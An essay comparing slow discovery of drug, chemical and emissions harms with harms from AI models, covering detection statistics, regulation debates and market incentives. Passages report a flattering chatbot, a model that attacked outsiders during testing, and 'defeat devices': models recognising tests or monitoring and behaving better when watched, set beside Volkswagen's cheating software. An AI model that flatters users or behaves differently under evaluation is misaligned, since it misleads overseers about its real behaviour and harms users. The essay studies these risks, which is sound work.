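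A high background rate makes a given added risk harder to detect. If a product adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a required sample of about 9,900 people when the background rate is also 1 in 1,000, but about 790,000 when the background rate is 1 in 10. But if the product multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, a higher background rate makes detection easier because there are more extra cases to count. Among patients like those in Tennessee, who had eight times as many heart attacks as the trials' comparison groups, about 530 patient-years would have been enough to detect the increase.

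### A harm that a billion users could hide

Suppose a chatbot raises the yearly rate of a serious event by 10%, from 1 in 1,000 people to 1.1 in 1,000. By the formula, detecting the increase would take about 810,000 person-years of use, which a billion users supply in about seven hours. Under the Office of Technology Assessment's stricter settings, which require a 95% chance of detection, the figure is 1.1 million, or 2.3 million with a control group of equal size. To examine 100 possible harms at once with such a control group, researchers would need 5.1 million person-years, which a billion users would supply in less than two days.

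This chatbot would injure 100,000 people a year, but the harm might still go unnoticed. A doctor who normally sees ten such patients a year would see 11, even if all of them used the chatbot. Having a billion users rather than a thousand would provide no more evidence unless somebody linked the developer's usage records to medical records.

Even with linked records, confounding could mimic or hide the effect. If users would suffer the event 10% more often than non-users even without the chatbot, a simple comparison of the two groups would show a 10% excess that the chatbot did not cause. If users would instead suffer it 10% less often, a chatbot that raised their risk by 10% would appear to have almost no effect, because 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

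A larger study reduces the effect of chance but not of bias. Chance typically moves the count by about 3.5% with 810,000 person-years and by only 0.1% with a billion, but a 10% bias is still 10%.

Biases of that size are common. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used the same British records to estimate the risk from current use of Vioxx in two ways. Their case-control study gave an increase of 18% (confidence interval 8% to 29%), while their comparison of patients with their own earlier use gave 83% (53% to 118%). The intervals do not overlap, so the choice of method must account for much of the gap. These methods might have detected a doubling of risk, but they could not reliably detect a rise of 10%.

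### Ranking the causes of slow discovery

Where onset delay was long, it affected discovery time more than any other factor. Thalidomide and DES both caused conspicuous injuries at many times the normal rate, but public proof took about four years for thalidomide and 24 for DES, almost entirely because of the difference in onset delay. The two asbestos cancers are consistent with this. A case of mesothelioma is much easier to attribute to asbestos than a case of lung cancer, but researchers proved the link with lung cancer first, probably because lung cancer appears 15 to 20 years sooner.

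The second cause is that records of use are not connected to records of harm. ChatGPT's two cases make a good comparison because they involved the same company and many of the same users. The flattery was visible in the replies, and OpenAI identified it within days. Any resulting illness would appear in records that OpenAI does not keep, and researchers are still arguing about it.

Vioxx allows an even closer comparison, because the harm was the same too. The European databases linked prescriptions to diagnoses and could have revealed the danger in 2000. The World Health Organization's collection of voluntary reports did not reach the usual alarm threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in those reports, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but most were not reported until the risk was public knowledge. The databases' advantage was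 probably less than the four years these dates suggest, because analysts might have waited up to a year for access to the data and the search did not correct for confounding.

The third factor is a small excess over the background rate, since the size of the excess determines whether a discovery takes one alert doctor or a large study. Thalidomide's relative risk was about 70 times that of Vioxx, yet the proof came only about a year sooner. Vioxx had randomised trials, while West Germany had no register of birth defects. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, write that thalidomide should have been easy to recognise, and blame the delay on doctors' unfamiliarity with drug safety problems. A good comparison can therefore make up for a small excess, but only up to a point. Any effect of DES on breast cancer, for example, is too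 small for even large studies to settle.

The number of users mattered least to how quickly a defect was discovered. Asbestos is a partial exception, because studies of the Rochdale factory had too few men who had worked there for at least 20 years. But that shortage was a result of the delay between exposure and disease.

The order of the second and third causes is the least certain, because these ten cases differ in many ways at once. Larger samples have the same problem. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that the first report of harm came a median of 5.5 years after launch for drugs that damaged the heart and 15 years for drugs that people abused. The type of harm may explain the gap, but the two groups of drugs also tended to act on the body in different ways.

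### Did producers' silence matter more than missing data?

Critics often blame slow discoveries on producers who knew of a danger and kept quiet, an explanation that fits some of these cases much better than others.

For thalidomide, missing data mattered more than concealment. Nobody has shown that Grünenthal had figures on deformed babies before McBride and Lenz warned about the drug, though when it learned of the danger is disputed. The company did play down reports of nerve damage, and news of that damage later led a father to suspect the drug. If it had publicised those reports in spring 1960, someone might have linked the drug to the deformities up to a year earlier.

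Silence explains even less of the delay for DES. The trial showing that the drug did not work was public, and for most of the 24 years the daughters were too young to have developed the cancer. The court in Sindell's case left open whether the manufacturers knew of the risk.

The reasons for the delay in the asbestos case changed over time. The early warnings were public. Gee and Greenberg describe a French factory inspector's 1906 report of about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, which was largely ignored. Later, the companies controlled much of the evidence. Before Doll's study, three internal investigations at Rochdale found no sign of extra lung cancer, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". The industry also had two unpublished American reports of excess cancers of the airways or lungs in mice. Poor analysis and secrecy both delayed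 the proof about lung cancer, and their effects are hard to separate. After the proof, the industry's resistance probably did more harm than any lack of data.

Vioxx offers the strongest evidence that withholding information slowed a discovery. Merck left trials unpublished and did not promptly disclose an increase in deaths among Alzheimer's patients. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that Merck also pressured doctors who raised questions, sometimes through their deans and department heads. Heinley, writing for Merck, denied that the company had acted improperly. If Ross and colleagues are right that the combined trials revealed the risk by June 2001, openness could have shortened the delay by about three years.

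But the FDA had the VIGOR results from June 2000. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the agency prepared two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001 and then asked Merck only for precautions on the label, although scientists had urged the agency to request further safety tests. Publishing everything would have helped, but a large placebo-controlled trial of heart safety might have settled the matter sooner than arguing over existing data, if it had begun in 2000.

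An older example shows how much harm can follow when existing data go unpublished. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeat in which nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. If the groups were about equal in size, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 50. Nobody published the trial, and drugs of that class probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s.

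As far as anyone knows, company silence does not explain the slow discoveries about AI models well. OpenAI itself published its findings about flattery and goblins. CrowdStrike could make its discovery only once someone thought of the right test, and there is no evidence that DeepSeek had already run it. OpenAI has usage records that outsiders lack, but it would still need medical records to measure harm related to psychosis.

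Secrecy is easier to prove after a lawsuit has forced a company to open its files, as happened to Merck, so the apparent innocence of other producers is weaker evidence than Merck's documents.

### The cases missing from the table

The older products are famous because people discovered the harm late, after many users had been injured, so they are a poor sample of defective products. Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 withdrawn drugs that were not chosen for their fame. Those launched after 1960 stayed on sale for a median of ten years before any country withdrew them. By that standard, thalidomide and Vioxx were withdrawn fairly quickly, after four and five years, and their fame owes more to the number of victims than to the delay.

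Defects that are discovered quickly attract less attention than those that stay hidden for years. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts that British researchers noticed in 1966 that one type of contraceptive pill had relatively more reports of blood clots than another. A case-control study linked the pill to clots later that year, though it found no difference between the two types. By 1969, researchers had traced the problem to the dose of oestrogen, and high-dose pills left the market in 1970. Leaving out such cases makes it harder to tell which features of the famous disasters delayed their discovery.

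The ranking leaves out defects that nobody has discovered, which probably distorts it. A product that slightly raises the risk of a common disease is the most likely to escape notice, so a small excess over the background rate may deserve to rank higher than third. Very long delays are also likely to be under-represented. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* studied 95 medicines withdrawn because of deaths and found one, ethyl nitrite, for which 127 years passed between the first reported use and the first reported death.

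Some evidence suggests that newer methods find harms that doctors miss. Onakpoya and colleagues found that case reports were the best evidence of harm for 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s but 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the later group contained only 26 drugs.

Histories of real defects also omit the false alarms. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, re-examined 47 anecdotal first reports that four leading medical journals published in 1963. According to Stricker and Psaty, 35 proved clearly correct and about a quarter did not.

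Good records can settle a false alarm quickly. In 1970 a Swedish doctor reported two children with Down's syndrome whose mothers had taken the pill before pregnancy, and one hospital had noticed an increase in such births. Data from Sweden's monitoring system showed that the syndrome was less common in the years when the pill was widely used than in earlier years. The public did not hear of the suspicion until the investigation was over.

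The AI cases are biased towards quick discoveries. Companies and testers chose to publish most of them. All the models are also less than three years old, so none could have had a discovery lag as long as that of DES.

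## How far the lessons carry to AI models

In 2019 Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, told a medical conference that machine learning reminded him of asbestos. According to Pearson's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*, he said machine learning was everywhere although nobody had explicitly installed it, and that people might regret its hidden effects only when it was "already too hard to get it all out". The Berkman Klein Center, which Zittrain directed, describes a later version of the argument, in which he pointed out that changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat had made Google's software identify it as guacamole, and that software that reads medical images might be just as easy to fool.

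The comparison with latent product defects fits models built into other products, because the product's owner may not know which model is inside or how to replace it. It fits chatbots less well, since OpenAI replaced a model that flattered users in about a day.

### Forever chemicals and drug approval

A 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, compares AI with PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay recommends that regulators look for AI harms that build up gradually, such as a hiring system consistently ranking certain candidates a little lower. It also recommends separating the scientific question of how large a risk is from the political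 question of whether to accept it. A 1983 report to the US government recommended this separation after agencies had produced very different risk estimates from the same studies.

The author concedes that the comparison has limits. The number of chemicals to regulate is limited, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor adjustment can change how safe a model is. Restricting systems that produce text also raises questions of free expression, which restricting industrial chemicals does not. The speed at which models change matters more for discovering defects. A chemical first sold in 1961 was still the same substance 40 years later, so even slow research on it remained relevant.

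Other writers want governments to regulate AI as they regulate medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper *An FDA for AI*, recommends seriously considering a system in which developers would need approval for their most advanced models. The AI Now Institute (2024) emphasises that the FDA's powers force companies to produce information, including evidence that a product works. *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, also proposed an approval system in October 2026.

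The older cases partly support these proposals. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by asking for evidence that the company did not have. If the law had required proof of benefit in the 1950s, it might have ended the use of DES in pregnancy. But the FDA had authorised DES for use in pregnancy, and it later approved Vioxx. A review lasting a year or two could not have revealed the cancer caused by DES, which took 19 years to appear.

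In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro (2026) objects that AI models are more like publications than drugs. He adds that companies often develop models in months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, and that anyone could still download models released abroad. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an advanced model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, and that large companies could survive the wait more easily than start-ups or university laboratories.

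The objection about time is strong for slow harms, because a review long enough to detect them would outlast the model. It is weaker for dispositions that testers can provoke in days. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI found that it tended to attack outsiders. Castro himself supports government testing, as long as companies do not need permission to release a model.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary testing. In May 2026 Castro reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had spoken of requiring advanced models to be "proven safe", but the June executive order set up a voluntary process, according to the Cato Institute (2026). In July an outgoing White House adviser ruled out formal licensing, as reported in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The Cato Institute is wary of an FDA for AI, but it argues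 that drug approval, unlike the White House's improvised approach, at least ties decisions to specific risks and allows companies due process.

Developers also disagree about how releases should be overseen. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Anthropic's proposal, modelled on aviation, would let the government block or reverse a release, while the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one. In July, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the industry and the government might settle on something like FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

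### Why discovery could be faster

Age, diet and genes affect how a patient reacts to a drug, but every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a tester who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them. Copies can still behave differently if their users give them different instructions or tools, so the tester needs to know those too. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also correct every copy at once. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that the driverless taxi company Waymo did something similar in June, when it recalled the software on its whole fleet after problems with several cars on highways.

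Stored conversations help with attribution, because a developer with a new suspicion can search old transcripts the same day. But the developer has to search the right ones. Anthropic's first search for security incidents missed one that had been in its records since January.

Testers can also rerun a case with one fact changed, as UK AISI did with Mythos 5's attack. With enough reruns, this removes confounding from tests of what the model does. Doll could not observe the same Rochdale workers without asbestos exposure, so he had to compare them with other people. Studies of a model's effects on users have the same problem, because if a user becomes ill after a month of conversations, nobody can rerun that month for the user.

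Withdrawing a hosted model ends new exposure almost immediately, but it does not stop injuries that are already developing, just as babies with limb defects continued to be born after thalidomide was withdrawn. A developer with these advantages also still has to work out which behaviour to look for.

### Why discovery could be slower, or come too late

Someone harmed by another person's use of AI may not know that a model was involved, whereas the parents of a thalidomide victim had a reason to ask questions. If a model writes insecure code for a shop's website, thieves may steal money from the shop's customers, who may never hear of the model. Diesel exhaust can likewise harm people who don't know the cause. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition describes a study that attributed about 11,400 deaths in the EU in 2015 to diesel vehicles emitting more nitrogen oxides than the limits allowed.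 Neither the drivers nor the victims' doctors had any way to notice.

Identical copies can also fail together. Suppose 100 people face the same unusual situation, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake. There is a 63% chance that at least one will make it, but less than one chance in ten million that ten or more will. Now suppose 100 copies of a model face the situation instead, and all make the same choice, which has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. The average number of mistakes is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no mistakes and a 1% chance of 100.

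This affects how early a warning comes. After 20 such situations, the 100 people would almost certainly have made several separate mistakes that their employer could learn from, but there would be an 82% chance that the copies had made none. Real copies fall between these extremes, because they receive different inputs and most produce their replies partly at random.

A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Patients finish their tablets, and owners can pay to remove asbestos from a building, but a downloaded model does not run out or wear out. DeepSeek could publish a corrected version of DeepSeek-R1 but could not make anyone use it. Many users would probably move to a better model anyway, though people who wanted the harmful behaviour would have a reason to keep the old one.

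Researchers proved the harms of thalidomide, DES, asbestos and Vioxx by counting victims. That method is useless if the first failure is so large that nobody gets the chance to prevent a second. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* calls such a failure speculative. It argues that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that misinterprets instructions would fail early and do little damage.

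Several AI cases fit that argument. For example, testers learned a great deal from Mythos 5's attack during a British test, and the attack did little harm. But the argument holds only if behaviour in small tasks predicts behaviour in large ones. A model that acts differently when it recognises a test, or when it gains more power, could pass every earlier stage.

### Evidence four models behind

Suppose a developer releases model A in January 2027 and replaces its model every six months. Heavy use of A makes some people ill, but only after two years. When the first people fall ill in January 2029, the developer is releasing its fourth model since A, so the evidence of harm is about a model four releases old.

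The number of replacements during the delay is the total delay divided by the life of each model. If it takes another six months for enough cases to accumulate and attribution takes a year, the delay is three and a half years, so the proof about A arrives when the developer is releasing its seventh successor. With an onset delay as long as that of DES, the evidence would arrive 38 models later. Some models last longer. GPT-4o was still in use a year after its launch, and if each model lasted a year, the two-year delay would span only two replacements.

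Whether the old evidence still matters depends on whether new models inherit the disposition. If each replacement has a 90% chance of keeping it, E has a 66% chance of having it after four replacements. If the chance is 50% each time, E's chance is 6%. The developer might not know either number, so it could reasonably treat the result as an urgent warning or as something of only historical interest.

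Asbestos companies had a similar excuse during what Gee and Greenberg call the latency lacuna, when they could say that the old factories had been dustier. An AI developer that has kept model A can check more easily, by giving A and E the same conversations and comparing their replies in an afternoon. But this answers the question only if researchers know which of A's behaviours made people ill. If they knew only that A's users became ill more often, they would find many differences between the models and have little idea which ones mattered.

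Frequent replacement also makes attribution harder. By January 2029, a regular user has spent six months with each of A, B, C and D. If everyone switched on the same days, researchers cannot tell which model caused the harm by comparing regular users. People who stopped using the chatbot before July 2027 used only A, but they may differ in other ways from those who continued. The developer could make attribution easier by keeping a random half of its users on each old model for a few months longer, though it would need to follow users' health for years.

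### Volkswagen's software

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits and still attract enough customers, so they decided to cheat. Official tests run cars on laboratory rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The engineers wrote software that recognised this sequence and turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving the software turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 sold in the United States had such software.

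The people who exposed Volkswagen were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesel cars were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), an engineering centre at West Virginia University. The council therefore asked CAFEE to test diesel cars sold in America. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award at about $69,387.

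For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. Two met the emissions limit in a laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, which used the same kind of exhaust treatment as the second, mostly stayed within the limit except on hilly rural roads. That made it harder to blame diesel technology in general. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens.

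Hills, traffic and hard acceleration all affect emissions, so a gap between laboratory and road measurements did not prove cheating. European researchers had been confirming such gaps since 2010 or 2011. Most people blamed an unrealistic laboratory test, according to amendments to a parliamentary report collected by Parltrack (2017). The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that most member states had not run further tests to explain the difference.

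Volkswagen employees used the same ambiguity for more than 18 months, giving American regulators test results and technical excuses that made the problem look innocent. In 2014 engineers also made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was turning. They installed the change in existing cars and told regulators that it was meant to improve durability and emissions. Engineers admitted the truth on 3 September 2015, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

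The discovery lag was therefore between six and seven years. More than four of those years passed before the university's engineers drove the cars on the road in spring 2013. As with DeepSeek's insecure code, most of the delay was because no one had yet made the right comparison. Obstruction caused much of the rest.

### Defeat devices that nobody installed

American law calls Volkswagen's software a defeat device. *AI Deception* (2023) compared it with AI systems that cheat safety tests, and mentioned a simulation in which evolving programs cheated a test meant to eliminate the ones that reproduced fastest. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, turns the comparison into a definition. A model has a defeat device if some feature of its inputs meets three conditions:

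- The feature is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
- The model behaves differently when the feature is present, and neither the model nor its developer declares this.
- The model's average score on the test's stated criterion is higher in tests than in ordinary use, or E(test) − E(use) > 0.

A model that openly refuses a dangerous request does not meet the definition, because it conceals nothing. Ferrara's example of a deliberate substitution is Meta's entry in a chatbot ranking in April 2025. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public.

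Ferrara's main claim is that training can produce a defeat device without anyone intending it. A model that earns rewards in situations resembling tests may learn to recognise tests. Ferrara cites a study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. This means that, given one test and one ordinary conversation, the model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Recognising tests is only one part of a defeat device, since a model could recognise every test and still behave as it does in ordinary use.

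The definition may also be too broad. GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while many tests scored single replies. Conversation length therefore seems to meet all three conditions, even if the model never recognised a test. Ferrara excludes ordinary failures on unfamiliar inputs, but only when no feature of the input triggers the change. The two problems may need different repairs, because a developer can fix a weakness in long conversations by training on more of them, but the same approach might teach a test-recognising model to recognise more tests.

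If a model behaved differently when tested, without anyone having designed it to, that would be harder to prove than Volkswagen's defeat device. There would be no engineers to confess and no design documents for prosecutors to find. A model might also detect signs that it was being monitored, whereas the cars' software could not detect the equipment measuring their exhaust. Finally, most dispositions have no equivalent of the legal limit for nitrogen oxides or the instrument that measured them.

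Measuring cars in ordinary use was the remedy that worked. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA said it would screen for defeat devices. The settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed them. The closest equivalent for AI models is to examine records of their real work, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, and to compare those records with test results for similar tasks.

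### The case for trusting the market

If makers of harmful models lose customers, get sued and damage their reputations, competition should favour models with good dispositions. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a strong case for this. It argues that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and cites self-driving car companies, whose different fortunes it attributes partly to safety. Waymo was cautious, had the best safety record and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results, lost its licence and was about to close when the essay appeared. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit.

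Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, provides a mathematical argument. One company supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each firm's cost per unit sold is

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, b measures how much accidents cost the firm when the training is imperfect, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. A firm with a safer model has lower costs, so it takes business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. The supplier, however, may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates do not capture all the benefit of a safer model.

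*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a person who can consult many models with different faults may do as well as someone with one perfect model, even if no single model is good. For instance, if one adviser favours airline X and another favours airline Y, a traveller can play them against each other. The conditions are easier to meet when the models' faults are more varied. But models that learn from each other's output, or from much the same data, may share their faults.

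These arguments are persuasive for harms that fall back on the buyer. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents damage firms' reputations or lead to fines. Suppose only a tenth of the harm ever costs the firm anything, so b is a tenth as large. If β is 0.5, sales stay the same and each piece of data has a fixed price, the firm will maximise its profit by buying only about 22% as much safety data, and accidents will be about 2.2 times as common. This choice is rational for the firm because other people bear most of the damage.

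Competition can reward bad dispositions. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which training models to win customers, votes or attention on social media could make them misaligned, and notes that the resulting harm usually falls on the public. OpenAI's test users seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o. Volkswagen cheated partly because an engine that met emissions limits without cheating would have attracted too few buyers.

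*AI as Normal Technology* concedes much of this. It describes races to the bottom on safety as extremely common, with examples from steamboats to meatpacking, and says that buyers find safety hard to judge. It attributes the poor record of social media partly to the difficulty of attributing harm, and expects some uses of AI to resemble social media more than transport. It therefore calls for regulation that makes companies pay for the damage they cause. Even in its best example, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator, rather than its customers, decided to take away its licence.

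### When the penalties arrived

The market protects users only if a penalty, or the fear of one, changes what a company sells before too many people are hurt. In most of the historical cases, neither came in time.

| Case | Commercial or legal pressure | Effect on what was sold |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A newspaper report in November 1961 | Withdrawal within hours, after four years of sales |
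| DES in pregnancy | A 1980 ruling that made it easier to sue | None in the United States, where that use had ended in 1971 |
| Vioxx | The main settlement in 2007 | None, because Merck had withdrawn the drug in 2004 |
| Volkswagen's diesel cars | Settlements in 2016 and 2017 | Repairs and road testing, after about seven years of sales |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users' complaints in April 2025 | Replacement within days |

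Thalidomide and ChatGPT show that bad publicity can work very quickly once people know about a defect. But publicity could not protect the mothers who took thalidomide before anyone linked it to their children's injuries. Asbestos gives even less reason for optimism. Some insurers had recognised the danger and were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918, yet the industry kept growing for decades.

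A defender of the market could reply that companies anticipate penalties. Merck may have withdrawn Vioxx partly because it feared lawsuits, even though the settlement came three years later. Volkswagen's American criminal and civil settlements announced by January 2017 came to about $20 billion, and their size may also have frightened other carmakers.

But a distant and uncertain penalty is a weak deterrent. To a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a 50% chance of paying $10 billion in eight years is equivalent to paying about $2.3 billion today. The managers who make the decision may also have left their posts by then. One of the executives charged in the Volkswagen case had stopped running engine development in 2011, four years before the company admitted the cheating. And the penalty may never come. The European Parliament's inquiry found that member states had imposed no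 financial or legal penalties on carmakers after the scandal, although national investigations suggested that most diesel cars used some strategy to defeat the tests.

If a developer replaces its model every six months, it will be selling the sixteenth successor by the time a penalty arrives eight years after a release. The developer would still have a reason to improve its testing and training, because it would be paying for the old model's harm out of the new one's sales. But the harmful model would have left the market long before, for other reasons.
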